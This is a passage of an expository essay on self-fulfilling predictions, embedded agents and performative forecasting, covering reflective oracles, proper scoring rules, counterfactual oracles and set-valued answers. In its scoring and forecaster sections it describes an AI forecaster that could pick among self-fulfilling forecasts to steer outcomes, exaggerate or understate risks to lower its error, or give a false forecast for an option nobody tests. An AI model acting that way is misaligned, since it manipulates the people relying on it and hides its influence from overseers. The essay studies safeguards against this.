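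This result holds despite self-refuting cases, which have no fixed point, because Pavlovic and Pavlovic's framework allows predictions to be uncertain and calculations to run forever without producing a result. They give the example of a bar that is empty on Fridays whenever people believe it will be full. A model of this bar can avoid refuting itself in either way, but a model that never produces a prediction is of little use for deciding whether to go.

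Dusko Pavlovic's course text *Language Processing in Humans and Computers* (2024) applies the construction to a man called Bob, who consults a learning machine called Uriel before he acts. Uriel first learns a model of its own predictions and then a model of how Bob behaves when he relies on them. Applying the second model to itself gives a prediction that Bob will fulfill if he believes it. Pavlovic adds that similar constructions can produce theories that explain away any counterexample.

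Pavlovic and Pavlovic find their result worrying because scientists expect theories to be falsifiable, and a self-confirming model passes every test that people carry out while they accept it. But the proof shows only that each process has at least one such model. Other models of the same process can still fail, and someone who accepts a self-confirming model is not necessarily deceived. For example, the woman who expects to cross the stream four times in ten has a self-confirming model, and she is right about her chances.

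## An agent that predicts its own actions as part of the world

Demski's robot chooses its credences, and its movements follow from them. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) chooses only its actions. It updates its credences by conditionalization, including those about what it will do next. This requires a strong assumption about the agent's *prior*, the credences it starts with.

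### Agents that stand outside the world

The standard picture comes from AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that give the probability of the next observation, given the history so far and AIXI's current action. It starts with some credence in every such program, with more in shorter ones. It conditionalizes on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward over time.

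AIXI has no hypotheses about its own actions. It treats them as coming from outside the world, so it learns nothing from an action until it sees the result. This causes problems when the world contains other agents that predict it or that work the same way it does.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues replace AIXI's hypotheses about the environment with hypotheses about *universes*. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ), and its prediction ρ is the weighted average of what the universes predict. Let h be the history so far. When the agent takes an action a, the weights become

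w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

and when it then observes e, they become

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

Both steps are conditionalization. AIXI takes only the second.

Suppose a robot can reach the same charger by a left or a right corridor, and gives equal credence to two universes. In one, the robot goes left 90 percent of the time and the charger works. In the other, it goes left 20 percent of the time and the charger is broken. Its credence that the charger works starts at 0.5, then rises to about 0.82 if it goes left or falls to about 0.11 if it goes right. AIXI's credence would stay at 0.5 until it saw the charger.

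The agent works out the reward it should expect given that it takes each action, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The robot therefore goes left, where it will find out whether the charger works. This way of choosing is evidential decision theory, and the usual objection is that going left doesn't repair the charger. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the agent's decision is an event inside the universe, so ignoring what it indicates would make the agent's predictions worse. That is a good reason to use the evidence in predicting, but a weaker reason to choose an action for the evidence it provides.

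Reaber objected that conditionalization becomes circular if Ruth's evidence has to include her reaction to that evidence. The agent here avoids this problem because it acts on credences it formed from the earlier history, and only then conditionalizes on having acted. But a similar circularity arises in the prior.

### A prior that has to contain its owner

Conditionalization leads an agent to the truth only if its prior gives the truth some weight. Economists call this a *grain of truth*, a term from 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Meulemans and colleagues' version requires some number C above 0 such that ρ gives every history at least C times the probability that the true universe gives it.

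When an agent is part of the universe it predicts, its prior can affect which universe is the true one, because with a different prior it might act differently. Ordinarily, the truth of a hypothesis doesn't depend on anyone's prior. Here, the prior must give weight to the universe that results from an agent's having that prior. This is a fixed-point condition, but a weaker one than f(c) = c, because the prior needs to put only some weight on the truth, which learning can then increase.

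Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two players are learning to predict each other, and the first player's hypotheses don't include the second's actual strategy. If she adds it, her best strategy may change to one missing from his hypotheses. If he then adds that one, his best strategy may change too.

Including every program doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a predictor that learns every computable world were itself a program. Someone could then write a world that runs the predictor at each step and outputs whichever of 0 and 1 the predictor thinks less likely. This world would be computable, but the predictor would never learn it. So no such predictor is computable, and a universe containing an agent that uses one isn't among the computable universes the agent considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth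 and Hutter, 2025) examines the consequences for "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions using only ordinary programs as hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues report that joint AIXI's own behavior lies outside those hypotheses, and that it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

For a long time, only small sets of strategies were known to work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Kalai and Lehrer for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a given round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who is sure that her opponent uses one of these strategies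 has a best reply that is also in the set.

### An oracle that answers some questions at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a much more general solution. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M can also consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it can answer at random.

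Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

- If the probability were above 0.8, the oracle would say yes and the program would always output 0, so the probability would be 0.
- If the probability were below 0.8, the oracle would say no and the program would always output 1, so the probability would be 1.
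- The probability must therefore be exactly 0.8. The oracle says yes 20 percent of the time, and the program outputs 1 the other 80 percent.

This resembles the brain scanner claim, but 0.8 is now exactly right, whereas a logical inductor's price only approaches the threshold. At the threshold, the reaction function can now take any value between 0 and 1, depending on how often the oracle returns yes, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The solution restricts the world instead of the believer, since nothing in such a world can reliably detect that a probability is exactly at a threshold. If Ruth's boss could detect this, Ruth would still have no correct credence.

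The selection problem also arises with a reflective oracle. Suppose another program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. The oracle could always say yes, always say no, or say each half the time. It would be correct in all three cases, and the definition of a reflective oracle allows them all, so the answer depends on which reflective oracle the world contains. (If the program instead output 1 on finding a proof that it would, Löb's theorem would imply that it outputs 1.) Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know.

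An agent with access to a reflective oracle can consider every program that consults the oracle, including agents like itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in 2016 to build versions of AIXI that can learn about one another. Wyeth and colleagues completed the solution with a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others use. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can keep revising its guesses so that they converge on the right answers, although it can never determine how close they are.

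Meulemans and colleagues extend the result to agents that predict whole universes. They also prove that another kind of oracle exists, which answers questions about the agent's own prediction ρ. Unlike reflective oracles, it doesn't assign made-up probabilities to the output of programs that run forever without producing any. But it requires all agents to share one prior, and it limits how often they can consult it, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether each prior has only one such ρ, so here too there may be several to choose from.

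### What the agent learns

If the prior contains a grain of truth, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions of the whole future approach those of someone who knows the true universe. This includes predictions of its own actions as well as its observations, and it holds even if other agents keep learning and changing. The total expected error over all time is at most −log w(λ), where λ is the true universe and w(λ) is its starting weight. If that weight is 1/1,024, the bound is 10 bits.

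We can apply this to the woman at the stream. Suppose an environment uses the oracle to find the agent's credence c that it will cross, then gives the agent a 0.2 + 0.5c chance of crossing. Universes with this environment are among the agent's hypotheses, so the gap between its credence and this chance must shrink toward zero, which happens only if c approaches 0.4. With the Alpine climber's function, the credence must end up near 0, 0.5 or 1 for the same reason, but we can't tell from this argument which one it will be.

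When the main version of the agent plans, it ignores its predictions of its own actions and looks only for the best action. Those predictions then come to match its behavior, much as Sarah Paul thinks people predict their actions from their decisions. Another version looks only one step ahead and relies on its predictions of its own actions for every step after that.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove what happens when several such agents play a game repeatedly, assuming that

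- everyone sees every action and knows their own payoffs,
- each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, and
- each agent gives every possible history some probability.

The agents then get arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. If all the agents use the same ρ, their behavior also approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they judge alternative actions by a common standard. If agents see different things or don't know how rewards work, only a weaker form of the first result holds.

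### Two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. They are identical, though neither knows this. Each starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α that the other's strategy was drawn independently from the same range of strategies.

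Let s be an agent's current credence that the other is a copy, and q the chance that an independent player would cooperate in this round. If the agent cooperates, a copy will too, so it expects

2(s + (1 − s)q).

If it defects, a copy will defect, so it expects

1 + 2(1 − s)q.

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent should cooperate when s is above 1/2. A standard agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own would expect the same q whether it cooperates or defects, so defecting would always earn it 1 more.

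Each round in which the players act alike is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior chance that a single strategy would produce the agent's moves so far. If the players are copies, one strategy has to produce those moves. If they are independent, two have to. Conditionalization therefore gives

s = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose 10 percent of strategies defect for as long as the other player does, and half of the rest switch to cooperating in each round. If α is 0.2, the agents behave as follows:

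| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Credence that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

They cooperate from then on, since further agreement can only raise s. But if α is 0.05, s rises toward 0.34 and never reaches 1/2, so they defect forever. They can't learn from later rounds that they are copies, because two copies that always defect look just like two independent players that always defect. If both had cooperated in the fifth round, s would have jumped to about 0.65 and they would have kept cooperating, but neither had a reason to cooperate in that round.

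The prior therefore determines which outcome occurs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents, and simpler universes deserve more weight. They prove that a prior based on program length always links the agent's policy to its environment to some extent, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and the proof doesn't show that α is large enough in any particular game.

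Agents on the standard picture can also learn to cooperate if their hypotheses allow the other player's move to depend on their own. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives some weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its action. It learns to cooperate because it thinks its cooperation causes the other player's. That belief is false, but nothing the agent sees contradicts it. The embedded agent behaves the same way, but they consider its reasoning more natural because it doesn't need this odd hypothesis.

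### Beliefs that experience never tests

In the limit, an agent that always cooperates gives its own defection a probability of 0, so its observations no longer determine what it should expect if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues specify that expectation by treating the agent's belief as the limit of beliefs that give defection a smaller and smaller positive probability. Defecting looks worse than cooperating if nearly all of that probability goes to both players defecting, and better if nearly all of it goes to the agent defecting alone. Both limits predict mutual cooperation, so the agent's observations can't distinguish them.

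This problem is general. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective equilibrium. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be a disaster, so it never departs and never finds out whether the belief is true. Treating actions as evidence can make this worse, because an agent can also believe that departing would itself show that it lives in a bad universe.

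An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never converge to the behavior that is best by its own beliefs, even with a grain of truth in its prior. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a case and suggest deliberate exploration as a remedy. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players on the standard picture who use Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know the game at first. Each player's strategy becomes nearly the best reply to what the others actually do. But exploration can lead an agent to do something it can't recover from.

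The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe is not computable, so nobody can build it. They expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit it would keep. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant praised the generality of reflective oracles but thought that agents based on them had major limitations. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underrated, but they see the need for unlimited computation as its main drawback, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

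Another difficulty, which unlimited computation wouldn't remove, is that all the agents have to consult the same oracle, so their predictions of one another have been made consistent before they meet. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and would like to do without it. Each agent can learn which universe it is in by conditionalization, but this doesn't explain how separate agents would come to share an oracle.

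## A forecaster with several self-fulfilling answers

A forecaster who chooses between fixed points decides other people's fates, while the Alpine climber mainly decides his own. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the system announces 0.1, the chance of success will be 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance will be 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also be accurate, but unstable, because 0.8 is a repelling fixed point.

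Suppose a thousand founders are in this position. If the system tells them all 0.1, about 100 will succeed, and if it tells them all 0.9, about 900 will. Its forecasts will match the results either way, so nobody could tell from its record that its choice of forecast had determined whether some 800 companies succeeded. Heitzig worries that the system is free to choose which influence to have. A capable system could use that freedom to bring about outcomes it favors, such as a world that is easier to predict. He doesn't object to the influence itself, since people consult forecasters to act on what they learn.

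### What scoring rewards

One possible safeguard is to reward the system for accuracy with a proper scoring rule. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied how such rules work when the forecast affects the outcome. In their setting, the expert knows the reaction function f, the person asking does not, and the expert announces the probability p with the highest expected score. They count an announcement as honest only if it is a fixed point of f.

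The problem is easiest to see with squared error. As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain, the expected error has two parts:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part comes from the gap between the forecast and the chance. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is highest when the chance is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who can't affect the event can reduce only the gap, so an honest forecast is best. A forecaster who can affect it can also reduce the variance, as the exaggerated forecast did for Perdomo and colleagues' coin.

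Suppose a newspaper announces the probability p of a bank run, and the chance of a run is then f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is 0.3, which has an expected squared error of 0.21. If the newspaper instead understates the risk by announcing 0.2, the chance of a run is 0.275 and the expected squared error is 0.205, the lowest possible.

This is the normal result, because moving a small distance d away from a fixed point adds only about d² to the error through the gap but usually changes the variance by an amount proportional to d. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reaction function drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. They also prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule (one under which only honesty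 is best in ordinary cases) and every fixed point between 0 and 1, some reaction function has only that fixed point but gives another forecast a higher score.

Their bounds limit how large the error can be. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, and there are two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the resulting chance by at most

L × |p − 1/2|.

In the bank example, this bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is exactly the gap between 0.2 and 0.275. If L is below 1, the forecast is also within L|p − 1/2|/(1 − L) of the fixed point. That bound is 0.1 here, which is again the exact distance. So a forecaster with little influence can't gain much by being dishonest.

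For events with two outcomes, someone who knows L can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as she likes, but the stakes then have to vary enormously. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

Even a rule that kept the forecaster close to a fixed point would give it a preference among fixed points. With two outcomes, the fixed point that scores best is always the highest or the lowest. Ordinary squared error is worse for the founder, because it gives the system a reason to exaggerate. With the formula that Heitzig uses for the founder's chances, the system's expected error is lowest if it announces 0 or 1. Her chance of success is then 0.05 or 0.95, and the expected error is 0.05 in both cases, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1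 or 0.9. Because the errors at 0 and 1 are equal, accuracy gives the system no reason to prefer her success to her failure.

Choosing the forecast with the smallest error can also favor the worse outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another bank, for which the self-fulfilling probabilities of a run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under their reaction function, the newspaper minimizes its squared error by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95 percent likely.

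A system might behave like this even if nobody trained it to influence events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this could happen. The system might search possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between systems might favor those that steer events. A system trained only on past data might learn to maximize its score and continue to do so where it can affect the result. Or developers might build the system by some method other than the usual one of gradually adjusting its parameters.

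### Changing what the forecaster is paid for

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the expected outcome. The person paying the forecaster estimates the variance from repeated outcomes and subtracts it from the error, so the forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. All fixed points then score equally well. But the method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and the founder has only one start-up. It also leaves the forecaster free to choose any fixed point.

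They also consider *conditional* forecasts. The founder could ask for her chance of success if the investors fund her and her chance if they don't. If the forecast affects her success only by affecting the funding, neither chance depends on what the system announces.

This allows a different kind of manipulation. Suppose she can choose between one product with a 50 percent chance of success and another with a 25 percent chance, and she will choose whichever has the better forecast. An honest system has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the system falsely gives the better product a 20 percent chance and forecasts the other honestly, she chooses the other, and the system's expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast, because she never makes that product.

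Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A more predictable choice raises every forecaster's score, so none gains by steering the decision-maker toward it. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the decision-maker always chooses the best option. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

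Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss repeated retraining, in which the system never compares fixed points. This removes the incentive to steer, but the fixed point the system reaches depends on accidents such as where training began. The founder could therefore still end up with a 0.1 chance of success when 0.9 was possible.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Another approach is to ask a question that the answer can't affect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the danger this approach is meant to prevent. A trusted system predicts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week, the company collapses as a result, and the system gets a perfect score for accuracy.

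*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, a mechanism hides the system's answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, the system gets no score and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its score therefore depends only on answers that nobody reads, so it does best by predicting what will happen when its answer is hidden. Manipulating its readers would not raise its score.

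Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. When people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the trained system predicted 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read that prediction. The self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. The system's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read but stayed high for those that people did read.

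Heitzig objects that this answers the wrong question. The founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer, so she knows the premise that nobody reads it is false. In his worked version of her case, her chance is 0.4 if the system gives no answer, but drops to about 0.31 if it announces 0.4.

His objection is convincing for the founder, but for some questions the counterfactual answer is the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Someone who asks which bridge will collapse if nobody acts can use the answer to repair the bridge and prevent the predicted collapse.

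### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes that the system instead announce a set of probabilities. If a fixed rule determines the set, the system doesn't have to choose among self-fulfilling answers. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the system announces the set C. Announcing a single number is the special case where C has one member. Declining to answer corresponds to the empty set, ∅, so f(∅) is the chance of success if the system declines.

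A natural first requirement is that f(C) should lie in C, so that the announcement is correct. But usually no single smallest set satisfies this. For the founder, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both do, and neither can be made smaller, so the system would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 always satisfies the requirement too, but it gives her no information.

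The requirement also ignores what she might do with the answer. If the system announces 0.1 to 0.4, she may decide that her own chance is between 0.3 and 0.4 and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires that every way of narrowing the set should lead to a chance inside it, and that the set should contain nothing else. If F(C) is the set of all chances f(C′) that could result from narrowing C to some smaller set C′, or from keeping C as it is, the requirement is

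F(C) = C.

Declining to answer counts as narrowing C to the empty set, so any acceptable set contains f(∅) and can't be empty. The system announces the smallest acceptable set.

The *Knaster–Tarski theorem* guarantees that this set exists. It concerns *complete lattices*, which are ordered collections in which every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. For sets of probabilities ordered by inclusion, these are the intersection and the union. The theorem covers any function that preserves the order, and F does, because a larger set has all the narrowings of a smaller one and more. In this case the proof is short:

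1. Call a set *safe* if every way of narrowing it leads to a chance inside it. The range from 0 to 1 is safe, so there is at least one.
2. Let M contain the numbers that belong to every safe set.
3. Any narrowing of M is also a narrowing of every safe set, so the resulting chance belongs to all of them, and therefore to M. So M is safe, and F(M) lies inside M.
4. Any narrowing of F(M) is also a narrowing of M, so it leads to a chance in F(M). This means F(M) is safe too, and M lies inside it. So F(M) = M.
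5. Every set that meets the requirement is safe and therefore contains M, which makes M the smallest.

Simon's proof that a correct public forecast exists needed the vote to respond continuously. This proof doesn't, so it also covers self-refuting cases.

### Calculating an interval

Intervals are the easiest answers to report. A simpler start-up might have a 0.4 chance of success if the system gives no answer, and a chance of 0.3 + 0.5m if the system announces an interval with midpoint m. A single number counts as an interval of zero width, so it is self-fulfilling only if m = 0.3 + 0.5m, which gives 0.6.

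The system starts with nothing and repeatedly adds whatever could result from the answer so far. In the table, it rounds intervals outward to two decimal places.

| Stage | Answer so far | Highest chance it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.575, rounded up to 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.40 to 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.595, rounded up to 0.60 |
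| 6 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 |

At stage 6 nothing new appears, so the system announces 0.40 to 0.60. If the founder accepts the whole interval, her chance is 0.55. If she narrows it to 0.6, her chance is 0.6, and if she narrows it to 0.4, her chance is 0.5. If she ignores the answer, her chance is 0.4. All four chances are inside the interval.

Without rounding, the upper end would approach 0.6 but never reach it. Heitzig shows that collecting all the stages can leave out the limit they approach, so he also restricts answers to sets that contain their own limits. He proves that the iteration then converges to the smallest such set, provided that small changes in the announced set cause only small changes in the chance. Rounding outward lets the calculation finish in a finite number of steps, and the rounded answer always contains the exact one.

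He also proves a general result about intervals. Suppose that raising a single-number forecast never lowers the chance, that the chance varies continuously with the forecast, and that announcing a range never produces a chance outside those its individual numbers would produce. Then the answer is the interval between the chance with no forecast and the fixed point reached by repeated correction starting from that chance.

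If the forecast doesn't affect the event, the method gives the ordinary single probability. But it gives a range whenever the only self-fulfilling number differs from the chance with no forecast. In this example, the system could have announced 0.6. It would have had no choice of answers to abuse, and the founder would have had a more precise answer. The interval also includes numbers such as 0.45 that would not become the event's actual chance however the interval was read. They are included only because an interval can't have gaps.

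### Self-fulfilling answers that the smallest set omits

In the original case, the founder's chance with no forecast is 0.4, which is below the repelling fixed point at 0.8. Repeated correction moves the forecast from 0.4 to about 0.31, then 0.27, and eventually to 0.1. It never gets near 0.8 or 0.9, so the smallest interval is 0.1 to 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, Heitzig calculates a set that runs from 0.1 to about 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.4. Both sets include the self-fulfilling answer 0.1 but leave out the other two, 0.8 and 0.9.

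Heitzig offers a variant that treats all the self-fulfilling answers alike. The system starts the iteration from a set containing every self-fulfilling number and the chance if no forecast is made, then announces the smallest acceptable set that contains them all. For the founder, that set is 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig describes the choice between the two versions as a real modeling decision between saying as little as possible and being even-handed.

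The wider answer is hard to use. A founder who hears "between 10 and 90 percent" learns that her prospects depend on what people believe about them, but she still doesn't know whether to leave her job. The announcement also affects her prospects. Heitzig assumes that uncertainty unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back toward 40 percent. Under his formula, her chance is about 41 percent if the forecaster announces 10 to 90 percent, and about 22 percent if the forecaster announces 10 to 40 percent. It would be 90 percent if the forecaster simply announced 90 percent.

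In a self-refuting case, the interval is as wide as possible. If Ruth's insecure boss reacted to a published forecast of her promotion instead of to her own credence, any acceptable interval would have to include both 0 and 1. The system would therefore announce the full range, and Ruth would learn nothing from it. Heitzig proves that his method gives the full range only when no smaller answer of the permitted kind would meet the requirement, so the forecast would be uninformative because of the situation, not the method.

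### Who chooses the rule

Heitzig's rule moves the choice from the system to the rule's designer, who decides between intervals and other sets, and between the smallest answer and the even-handed one. These decisions change the founder's chances. The result also depends heavily on what the founder's chance would be without a forecast. If that chance were 0.79, the interval version would give 0.1 to 0.79, but if it were 0.81, the answer would be 0.81 to 0.9. A small error in estimating it could therefore reverse the message. Still, other people can inspect and debate a published rule, which they can't do with a preference hidden inside the system.

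*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that similarly assigns the choice to a program separate from the Predictor, called the Scaffold. The Predictor estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold decides what to release. If the Predictor's estimates imply several fixed points, the Scaffold picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as safety. If there are none, it can pick a number that is close to being a fixed point.

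Heitzig suggests his rule as a criterion for this step, although he acknowledges that the Scaffold releases one output and his rule produces a set. If the failure of the founder's company counts as a harm, a rule that minimizes harm would favor announcing 0.9, while Heitzig's smallest interval would leave her with a chance of about 0.22. Neutrality is a drawback when one self-fulfilling answer is clearly better for everyone, and is most useful when people disagree about which outcome is better, as they do in an election.

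Both rules depend on the system's estimates of what each possible announcement would lead to. As with Demski's robot, experience tests only the estimate for the announcement the system makes. A system could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still rule out 0.9, either because it wrongly estimated how the founder would react to hearing that number or because it had learned to distort its estimates. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such distortion by never rewarding the Predictor for the consequences of its forecasts during training. They prove that a dangerous Predictor is then unlikely, assuming that such Predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favor them by accident. Heitzig leaves open how a system should estimate reactions to announcements it never makes.
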